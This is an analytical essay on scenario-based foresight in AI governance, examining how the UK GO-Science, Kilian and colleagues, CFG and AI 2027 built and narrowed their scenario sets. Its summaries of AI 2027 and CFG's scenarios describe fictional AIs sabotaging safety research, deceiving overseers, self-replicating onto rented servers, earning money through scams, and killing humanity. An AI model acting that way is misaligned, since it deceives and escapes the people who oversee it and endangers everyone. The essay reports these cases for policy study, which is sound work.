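# Scenario-based foresight for AI governance

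## What scenarios, forecasts and plans each claim

Scenario-based foresight is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Analysts write a few different accounts of how the coming years could go, then ask how a law, an agency or a company would fare in each. Military planners used the method first, in the 1950s, and large companies took it up in the 1970s. People who work on AI governance now use it too. AI governance means the laws, agencies, company rules and international agreements that steer how companies build and use AI.

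*Defining scenario* (2018) notes that scholars in the field admit to considerable confusion about what "scenario" means. Here a *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go, without a claim that it will. A *forecast* states how likely an event is, or when to expect it. A *plan* sets out what somebody will do.

### One question, answered three ways

Will a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models, be subject to binding outside audit by 2030? Developers publish thresholds of dangerous capability at which they promise to take extra precautions, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these thresholds differ between companies and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

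A forecaster might answer "35 percent". (This figure and the events in the stories below are invented.) Before answering, the forecaster has to define what counts, including whether a law in one country is enough and whether an auditor whom the company picks and pays is an outside auditor. The forecaster is then committed to a claim that others can check. One outcome cannot prove 35 percent wrong, but if the same person makes a hundred forecasts at 35 percent, about 35 of the events should happen.

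A scenario writer answers the question with a story. In 2027 a faulty AI system knocks out a hospital chain's records. Public anger leads the legislature to pass an audit law in 2028, and the first audits begin a year later. The new agency cannot hire people who know how to examine a training run, because developers pay them several times as much, so its auditors work from summaries that the developers write. By 2030 the answer to the question is yes, but the audits find almost nothing. The writer does not say how likely any of this is, but lays out a chain of causes that readers can challenge one step at a time.

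A regulator's plan might be to hire twenty technical examiners by the end of 2027, and to draft audit rules now so that a minister can present them within a month of a serious accident. A plan can be wise or foolish, but events do not make it true or false as they do a forecast. It still depends on beliefs about the future. Mengesha and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which planners rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not account for the asymptomatic spread that marked COVID-19. Some AI developers have partly avoided this dependence by making if-then commitments, which name a threshold and the measure it triggers, and so do not need a date.

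### How a set of scenarios fits together

A single scenario shows little, so analysts write a *scenario set*, a few scenarios built together for comparison. In another scenario, the hospital accident never happens. Developers sign a voluntary pledge in 2027, each company chooses its own auditor and what to show it, an audit bill fails in committee in 2028, and the answer in 2030 is no.

Each story follows a *path*, the sequence of events that leads from today to the scenario's end. The two paths separate in 2027 at a *branch point*, an event or decision that splits one path into two or more. Whether a serious accident happens while legislators are still paying attention is a *critical uncertainty*, an unknown factor that greatly affects the outcome and differs between the scenarios. Each path also has an *institutional trajectory*, which is how laws, agencies, company rules and international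 agreements change along it. On one path, legislators pass a statute and an understaffed agency follows, while the other path has only a pledge that is later made slightly longer.

The audit question has opposite answers in the two stories, but in both, outsiders end up relying on whatever the companies choose to tell them. A *convergent failure* is a breakdown in governance that occurs in several otherwise different scenarios. Fioretti (2025) defends the general idea in *The Structure of Scenarios*, arguing that analysts with too little information for reliable probabilities can still study which different alternatives share a consequence and which similar-looking alternatives lead to different ones.

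A *robust policy* does acceptably well in every scenario of a set. In the example, hiring technical examiners early may qualify, since a statutory agency would need them and they could also scrutinize what the voluntary auditors publish. Analysts check robustness with a *stress test*, in which they work through, step by step, how the policy would perform if a given scenario came about. Mengesha and colleagues sketch one for a model that copies itself from its developer's servers onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would notice if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would need to get the machines switched off.

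A search for robust policies will tend to find ones that help a little in many scenarios but may be decisive in very few. In a pilot, the same team rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule because they helped in so many scenarios. However, institutional mobilisation was rated as enough to stop the crisis outright in only 4 percent of them. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they treat the ranking as tentative.

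A plan that works in every scenario in a set may still fail in others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) sets a harder standard, requiring policies and institutions to keep working when conditions shift in ways that developers did not anticipate. Testing against a finite set of scenarios cannot show that policies and institutions meet this standard.

*Morphological analysis* means listing every combination of values of the critical uncertainties and removing the inconsistent ones. Three uncertainties with two values each give eight combinations. *Coverage* is the share of total probability that a set of scenarios accounts for. The two audit stories have low coverage because a law could also pass without any accident, a law could pass and then be struck down in court, or generous salaries could give the agency all the examiners it wants.

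### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn developed the method in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. There were no past nuclear wars to compare. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, says that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where actual examples are scarce. It already describes branching points that depend on critical choices, and it plainly denies that the scenario is a predictive device.

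The corporate planners Ian Wilson, at General Electric, and Pierre Wack, at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method into business and changed what "scenario" meant. Kahn had used the word for the steps from the present to the future. According to Millett, Wilson and Wack used it for an alternative future state, regardless of the steps that led there. Governance needs the steps, because a minister or regulator can only intervene somewhere along them.

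Wack set out his reasons in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), after the 1973 oil crisis had made the method famous. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will be much like today's. This works until something large shifts, and then the forecast fails just when the company needs it most. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median forecast of five prominent US forecasters was 2.1 percent growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack argued that hiring better forecasters would not help, because no single right projection follows from past behaviour. He thought managers should accept uncertainty, try to understand it and make it part of their reasoning, and that they needed to consider several futures to do so.

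Shell's planners found it easier to write several scenarios than to make them useful for decisions. At Shell's French company, Wack combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios, but these yielded only obvious and conflicting strategies. Another set of four gave Shell's top managers nothing to act on. So the planners looked for *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict roughly when its effects will reach each city downstream. In oil, the planners similarly found that Iran's reserves would fall quickly relative to its production under all the 1971 scenarios, which gave Iran a reason to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than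 it could usefully spend, except in a low-growth world.

In September 1972 Shell's managers saw six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975. In the B family there was enough oil, and Wack's team wrote it largely to show how much luck that would take. One B scenario required three miracles, the first in exploration. Shell's staff gave a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, and only a very small chance of finding them in every province. (With three provinces and independent odds, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 percent.) Wack describes the A family as the most likely outcome, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it in the following months. By 1973 his team considered the disruption certain, though not its date, its size or the reactions to it. The embargo came that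 autumn.

Shell's scenario planning, the most famous case of the method, included a forecast. Wack attached no number to a whole scenario, but he openly ranked the two families of scenarios by likelihood and used the improbable one to push managers towards the other. This fits poorly with how the story is usually told. Harvard Business Review (2013) described Shell-style scenario planning as never really having been about predicting the future, and Millett writes that Wack's team produced two alternative futures and applied no probabilities to them.

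### Why AI governance took it up

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks from AI, recommends scenarios because it argues that neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases, but there are no known cases of earlier civilisations facing transformative AI. Kahn faced a similar shortage of past cases. In one long tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) and subject experts debated for months, and their estimates of extinction risk from AI did not converge.

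A RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), supports much of this. Language models largely drafted the text, and the researchers checked it. The review cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound similar. Even people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions, and too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show whose judgement is reliable. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

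AI scenarios range from the five possible worlds in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* to the detailed narrative of rapid capability gains in *AI 2027*.

The case for scenarios is stronger for questions with no past record or trend to forecast from. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value. On the audit question, forecasters can look at how often and how fast legislatures imposed outside audits on banks and listed companies, then argue about whether AI developers resemble them. No such record exists for how an audit agency would cope in the month after a model escaped its developer's control. Scenario users still need forecasts, though. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Choosing a strategy therefore requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

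### Three claims in one exercise

Readers of a scenario set may conclude that a failure could happen, that it happens in several different futures, or that it is likely, and each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence.

A scenario claims only that something could happen, which is the weakest of the three claims. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, applies a common standard under which a scenario is plausible if it can happen, and plausibility does not rank one scenario above another. The relevant evidence is about whether each step could work, such as whether an agency's pay scale would really keep out the examiners it needs, or whether a developer could lawfully hand over summaries in place of its records. One impossible step is enough to make the scenario implausible. Shell's planners thought that the output their three-miracles scenario required from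 Saudi Arabia, Africa, Alaska and Canada was such a step.

To show that a failure happens in several different futures, analysts need scenarios that differ in structure, because variations on one base case share most of their assumptions. The failure must also result from each scenario's own events. Shell's finding about Iran meets these conditions reasonably well, because the planners traced Iran's reserves separately under different production paths. A set of national planning scenarios for US emergency managers meets them poorly. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of its 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, so the need for counter-terrorist capabilities would recur whatever the real risk. Their own library deliberately favours disaster, because they chose more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination of assumptions. That makes sense for crisis preparation, but it means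 that the share of scenarios in which something goes wrong cannot be treated as a probability.

A claim that something is likely is a forecast, so it needs support from base rates, trends that have held up, or people whose earlier probability estimates proved sound. Suppose four scenarios all end with an audit regime that finds nothing, and together they cover 10 percent of the probability. The chance of that failure is then at least 10 percent, but it could be as high as 95 percent, depending on the futures that nobody wrote down. Readers can easily forget those other futures after reading the four scenarios closely. The Hudson Institute text says that scenarios have the merit of dramatising the possibilities they focus on, and adds in parentheses that they may do little or nothing for the rest.

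## Choosing a few scenarios from many combinations

Nobody can write out every possible future, so people building a scenario set must choose a few. Their choice limits what anyone can later learn by comparing the results.

The simplest scenario sets vary a single uncertainty. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek (2023) varied the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. As Convergence Analysis summarises his three scenarios, business goes on as usual, AGI arrives in about twenty years, or it arrives in about five. In the slides for *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute (JVI), Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent. If the three do not overlap, together they cover more than 30 percent of the probability. None of the larger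 sets described below has a comparable minimum for the probability it covers.

AGI could arrive at any date, so Korinek's three dates leave gaps. For example, AGI in twelve years fits none of the scenarios well. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down by 2030. This narrows the gaps, but the scenarios still vary only the pace of progress.

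The larger drawback of using a single uncertainty is that it cannot show how two uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis illustrates this with a classification from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has sorted futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic by how hard it turns out to be to make AI safe. Combining these three values with Korinek's three gives nine scenarios. If only timing is considered, AGI in twenty years may look better than AGI in five, because there is more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier arrival might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. An analyst who ranks the dates before considering the difficulty of safety will miss this.

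Analysts usually combine uncertainties in a two-by-two grid. They pick two uncertainties, take two extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), for example, crosses the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills. The grid is probably popular largely because readers can keep four stories in mind. But everything outside the two axes is left to whoever writes each story. Suppose someone put the audit question from the previous section on a grid, with a serious accident on one axis and an audit law on the other. The writer would then decide, with no guidance from the grid, whether the new agency could hire competent examiners, even though that determines whether the audits find anything.

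Adding axes solves this, but it multiplies the combinations to consider. Convergence Analysis describes a paper by Hua and Belfield on whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. The uncertainties Hua and Belfield consider can combine in 486 ways. They assessed each uncertainty separately, which was manageable but left out how the uncertainties affect one another. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through combinations by hand for at most about four to six uncertainties.

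### Morphological analysis, step by step

Morphological analysis avoids this limit by checking pairs of values instead of whole futures. In a small version of the audit question, the analyst starts with the eight combinations of three yes-or-no uncertainties: whether a serious accident happens by 2028, whether the legislature passes an audit law, and whether auditors have a legal right to a developer's internal records.

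The analyst then checks whether each pair of values from different uncertainties can both be true. If only an audit law could create the right to see records, then "no audit law" and "legal right to records" contradict each other. Ruling out that pair removes two of the eight combinations, one with an accident and one without, and leaves six. The analyst keeps the combination in which no audit law follows an accident, though it may look odd, because legislatures often fail to act.

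This check is called a cross-consistency assessment, and it saves a lot of work on larger problems. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) calculate that four uncertainties with four values each produce 256 combinations but only 96 pairs to check.

Some pairs fail the check because they are contradictory by definition, which anyone can verify. More often, a pair fails because the analyst finds it hard to believe. That judgment is a small forecast, even if the analyst declines to put probabilities on the finished scenarios. The check also leaves far too many combinations to write up, so the scenario builders need another way to narrow them to a handful.

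### The UK government: 32 combinations, 13 survivors, five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. Workshops and desk research produced 27 smaller uncertainties, which the office grouped into five broad ones: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

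For each of the five axes, GO-Science wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. At one end of the access axis, large technology companies own most systems and let customers reach them over the internet. At the other, start-ups and open-source developers supply models that people can run themselves. GO-Science called this two-outcome version an unrealistic simplification and used it only to reduce the number of combinations. It restored intermediate values when it wrote the stories.

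Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office used the votes to choose five that it judged sufficiently diverse and interesting ("diverse and informative" in its later edition). This last stage was meant to find contrast, so the eight combinations dropped were not necessarily considered less likely than the five kept.

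GO-Science scored the finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each axis. Here they run from the least capable AI to the most capable:

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Access | Use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
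| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Across the five scenarios, access takes only the values 1 and 5, as one would expect of a set chosen for contrast, and cooperation never rises above 3. The office never claimed to have shown that close cooperation between countries by 2030 is impossible, but readers would conclude this if they took the scenarios as a cross-section of the future.

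GO-Science deliberately left out scenarios that were largely benign. It also left out new UK government action, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. Most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require policy, so a benign scenario without any was hard to justify. The office concedes that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are a sensible baseline for testing policies, but none of the five, as written, describes a future that the office expects.

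GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) uses the same approach. It again leaves out new UK policy, and it treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope. It now has six uncertainties, because the office separated worker displacement from AI adoption, and it again has five scenarios, one of them added for balance. Six axes with two ends each would give 64 combinations. The methodology chapter describes the original reduction from 32 combinations to 13 and then to five, but gives no count for six axes.

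GO-Science also uses a five-point scale to score the new scenarios. The scale is relative, so a 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Six axes with five points each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible profiles, many of them nearly alike.

GO-Science acknowledges that none of its five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption. It generally assumed that more capable AI would be adopted more widely, because people trust reliable systems and find more uses for them. In Slow Burn, where progress stalls, capability and adoption both score 1. In Transformation Economy, capability scores 3 and adoption 5. GO-Science accepts that capable systems could still go largely unused if access is restricted or if laws, habits and public distrust limit their use. A health department that expects its lawyers to keep capable systems out of hospitals for a decade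 would have to write that scenario itself.

The office also says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. This makes coverage hard to calculate, because someone first has to decide how closely events must match a scenario to count. A future with the job losses of one scenario and the diplomacy of another may match none of them.

### Four scenarios from expert ratings

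Kilian and colleagues tried to rely more on expert ratings to select scenarios. They split the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition, the kind of organisation that gets there first and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The transition, for example, can be slow, moderate and uncontrolled, moderate and competitive, or fast. The text counts 47 conditions, but the appendix defines 46, with four conditions in four of the dimensions and three in the other ten. The published total of 15,116,544 combinations (4⁴ × 3¹⁰) is based on those 46.

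They then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums and conferences, ending up with 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Respondents judged each condition separately, and the researchers averaged the scores for every pair of conditions. AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive transition had 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair scored about 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood.

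This produced 1,120 pairs. K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar data points, divided them into four clusters. The researchers assigned each condition to the cluster where it scored highest and wrote one scenario for each cluster. In one, Balancing Act, AI advances slowly and countries turn inward. In another, Emergence, a state outside the West makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

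The algorithm compared pairs of conditions and did not search all fifteen million possible futures. The number of pairs is puzzling, because 46 conditions in 14 dimensions allow only 981 distinct pairs of conditions from different dimensions. A more serious problem is that the average of two separate ratings contains no information about whether two conditions belong together. Two conditions can end up in the same scenario because respondents found them about equally likely and equally alarming. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge some odd results. In the Accelerating Change scenario, monopolies and rival blocs compete for dominance while safety standards and governance improve anyway. That could happen, but the ratings are not evidence that it would.

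The number of scenarios, four, was also a choice rather than a result of the data, because the user of k-means sets the number of clusters. Kilian and colleagues note that a user could ask for as few as two or as many as ten.

The likelihood scores can show which conditions respondents found more likely than others, but they should not be read as probabilities. Respondents gave 42 percent to high-level AI within 20 years, 66 percent to 20 to 40 years, and 43 percent to more than 40 years. These windows barely overlap, yet the scores add up to 151 percent. The scores therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of the future the four scenarios cover.

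Convergence Analysis favors the method because it reduces an unmanageable number of uncertainties to a few scenarios that people can reason about. It adds that the clusters are only as reliable for prediction as the experts who supplied the ratings. Even that seems generous, because averaging separate ratings discards whatever the experts knew about how the conditions fit together. The four scenarios do cover a range of severity. The researchers rate one of them, Emergence, as somewhat unlikely but include it because its impact would be very high.

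### From 512 combinations to 210, and from 210 to about ten

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. It published more of its process than most scenario builders do, so outsiders can repeat part of the selection.

CFG began with 25 candidate factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible and stood at a useful point in the chain of causes. A crisis over Taiwan was too far upstream, in its view, and job losses were too far downstream. (An invasion of Taiwan still occurs in one of the finished scenarios.) It then turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions:

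- Can AI agents reliably carry out tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs?
- Can AI speed up AI research and development at least threefold?
- Are the guardrails in closed models, which only their developers control, and in biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know a method of alignment, meaning a way to make AI systems share their developer's goals, that still works when people can no longer check the systems' output?
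- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Is there a powerful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement that restricts the development of dangerous models?

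Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG lists four groups of answers that it removed:

| What CFG removed | CFG's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved, AI research not automated | Alignment matters less when systems are weaker | 384 |
| US–China race, AI research not automated | Governments would probably not race without rapid gains from automated research | 320 |
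| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no international agreement | The first two cannot both be true unless there is an international agreement | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | 210 |

CFG does not print the right-hand column, but it can be calculated from the exclusions. The rules on alignment and on the race must be counted together because both depend on whether AI research is automated. Together they involve three yes-or-no answers, and they allow five of the eight possible combinations. The front-runner rule involves three other answers and removes one of their eight combinations. The open-weight rule involves two more and removes one of their four. This leaves 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210 combinations.

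Only two of the rules concern what could happen, and both are open to dispute. CFG calls a US–China race without automated research unrealistic, but governments might start competing projects because they expect automation, before anyone has achieved it. For the front-runner rule, CFG defines a narrow US lead inconsistently, as less than a year in its list of parameters but at least a year in its explanation of the exclusion. Only the first definition fits the rule, since an American front-runner would have to be at least a year ahead of China. Even with that definition, the rule read literally excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, because the leading American company, being behind, would count as "less than 1 year ahead". Policymakers in Washington or Brussels might well want to see that scenario.

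CFG removed the other two groups because it considered them less relevant. For open-weight models, it writes that it left out the harmless version because misuse matters more for anticipatory governance and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, "not because it is unlikely". CFG's two rules about what could happen would have left 336 combinations on their own, and it removed another 126 as less relevant.

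CFG's formula for the open-weight exclusion contradicts its prose. In the prose, CFG drops combinations that have powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. The formula is "Powerful open-weight models = 1, Guardrails against misuse = 0", where 0 means that guardrails fail. Taken literally, it would delete the misuse scenarios that CFG wanted to keep. Either version leaves 210 combinations, 70 of which include powerful open-weight models, but guardrails fail in all 70 under the prose and in none under the formula. CFG presumably meant the prose. Even a corrected formula would fit awkwardly, because the guardrails question covers closed models and biological design tools, and people can misuse an open-weight model however well the closed ones are protected.

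To narrow 210 combinations to about ten, CFG's staff looked for broad states of the world that they thought the set must contain, then asked whether variations within each would change what a policymaker should do. There is no published rule for this step. One such state was escalating rivalry between the US and China, which they defined by automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. These three conditions hold in 24 of the 210 combinations. Only some of the 24 have powerful open-weight models, and alignment is solved in only half. CFG folded such differences into other scenarios when they did not alter the main story.

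Each of the ten scenarios represents 21 combinations on average, and the staff used their judgement to choose each representative. CFG writes in one place that it had no fixed number in mind, and in another that it aimed for at most ten. It acknowledges that people differ about what is plausible and relevant, and it does not claim that others could replicate its method everywhere. Another competent team could start from the same 210 combinations and choose a noticeably different set of ten.

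CFG revised the ten scenarios after a group of 20 experts, which excluded people with direct industry affiliations, commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so CFG kept both possibilities as paired endings to one story. It added another ending because of the success of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. These changes probably made the scenarios better informed, but they also took the set further from the original grid, so the 512 combinations can't be used to justify the finished stories.

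### What the chosen few can stand for

Even a complete list of the surviving combinations does not show how likely an outcome is. An outcome found in half of CFG's 210 combinations does not necessarily have a 50 percent chance, because each combination counts once, however likely it is, and the total depends on how the builders divided up their uncertainties. GO-Science, for example, doubled its number of possible combinations from 32 to 64 by separating worker displacement from adoption.

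Selecting for contrast distorts the picture further, because it drops most of the futures that resemble each other, and those may be the likely ones. In an invented example, 13 combinations survive a consistency check and account for all the probability. Six are variations on one future and share 70 percent of the probability equally, while the other seven share the remaining 30 percent equally. Experts who want five contrasting scenarios will take one of the six and four of the seven, which together cover about 29 percent. Five of the six similar ones would cover 58 percent, but they would make a poor set for planning, since a department would be preparing for the same future five times. Contrast is worth having, but here it halves the coverage, and readers of the finished set cannot see that.

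Selecting scenarios for relevance can also create a pattern that looks like a finding. Guardrails failed in exactly half of the combinations with powerful open-weight models before CFG applied its open-weight rule, and in all of them afterwards. This rule is why large-scale misuse accompanies powerful open-weight models throughout the set.

Both organisations had good reasons for choosing their scenarios this way. CFG wanted to help policymakers without giving them too much to read, and a future in which open-weight models do no great harm gives an emergency planner little to prepare for. GO-Science wanted officials to think beyond the future they already expect, and scenarios in which every policy succeeds would not help them do that. Neither organisation presents its scenarios as a representative sample of what will happen.

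CFG's reasons for leaving out the mild futures are strongest for policies that do little harm if they prove unnecessary. If a government is deciding whether to hire twenty technical examiners, the omission does not matter much, because in a mild future the examiners would at worst have too little to do. But a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would take cheap and adaptable tools away from researchers and small companies, and it would do the most damage for the least benefit in a future where hardly anyone misuses such models on a large scale. CFG thought that future plausible but left it out. A government that tested the ban only against CFG's set would see the harm the ban might prevent, but not the case in which the ban was a mistake. It should write that scenario and add it before testing the ban.

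## Written paths that split at a decision

A combination of answers such as "automated AI research, a narrow American lead, no international agreement" describes a situation, but not how it came about or what the people in it would do next. To work that out, some scenario writers start from the present. They write the next few months, ask what each company, agency and government would do given its incentives, and use the answers to write the following period. Where a decision could plausibly go either way, they can split the path and write both branches.

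*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applies this method at unusual length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario in April 2025. The five authors started with mid-2025 and kept asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. By their own account, they scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments. The exercises are especially helpful for understanding incentives, because each player looks for moves that benefit their own side.

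*AI 2027* describes what seemed most likely to its authors at each step, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario. The whole path can still be unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰). The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

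### One committee vote in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. For example, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as if the noise were disrupting subtle sabotage.

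In October somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is weak and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The CEO suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

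The path splits here. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) arrives in December 2027. By 2030, an AI that inherited the goals of both the American and Chinese systems has killed almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who put the same questions to isolated copies and get contradictory answers. The contradictions are enough to justify shutting Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in text that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

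OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, so the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged Oversight Committee has between ten and twenty members, half of them executives and half officials, including the President. All must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty, but neither government trusts the technology for detecting violations, and they reach no agreement.

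The AI Futures Project writes in the online edition of *AI 2027* that it doesn't endorse many of the choices on either path, although it thinks voting to slow down was the better choice. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### CFG's five openings and ten endings

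CFG's ten finished scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) come in five pairs. The two scenarios in each pair share one story for at least two years of story time, then end differently.

| Shared opening | What differs | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Whether one last, very large training run succeeds | A Bright Winter | Decentralised Mayhem |
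| Big AI | Whether the dominant companies use their power against governments | The Agent Economy | Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to detect and correct deceptive AI | Licensed Utopia | Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | Hot War | Multipolar World |
| Take-off | Whether AI systems only pretend to serve people | The Cognitive Revolution | Loss of Control |

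Arms Race contains the closest parallel to the committee vote in *AI 2027*. The US government has secretly pooled the work of three leading AI companies, while China has merged its own companies into a consortium and stolen American models. In July 2028 the Chinese President proposes a joint pause on military AI and ties it to China's actions in the Taiwan Strait. The US refuses because nobody could verify compliance.

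A month later, in Hot War, Chinese troops land in Taiwan. Both militaries have automated much of their command, so retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. The story ends with the US threatening a nuclear response to further attacks on its data centres. In Multipolar World, Chinese ships surround the island instead. The US issues a 72-hour ultimatum, China threatens nuclear escalation, and the US President offers concessions. Both countries pause some military AI programmes, and the EU and several neutral countries help station auditors at major data centres and chip factories. The US had recently rejected a pause because it could not verify it with confidence. It still cannot, but the risk of nuclear war leads it to accept one.

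The Plateau splits on the result of a company's training run rather than on a government's decision. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the results disappoint, investors leave and people gradually get used to the AI they have. If the run succeeds, a rival matches it within four months and releases an open-weight model. By December 2027 a research collective has removed the model's safeguards. Governments had seen little reason to restrict open models, which were useful in public services, but after a wave of ransomware they hurriedly ban publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU also turns its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into a police force with emergency powers.

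The Diplomacy endings also depend mostly on a scientific result. An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, largely from scams and theft, which frightens governments into cooperating. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but let them continue development internally. In Licensed Utopia, researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems. Under a treaty that follows, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects developers and enforces their licences. The release ban is in force at the start of both endings, but it badly holds back safety research only in Unstable Pause, where new systems reason in a form that people cannot read and the ban stops outside researchers from studying them.

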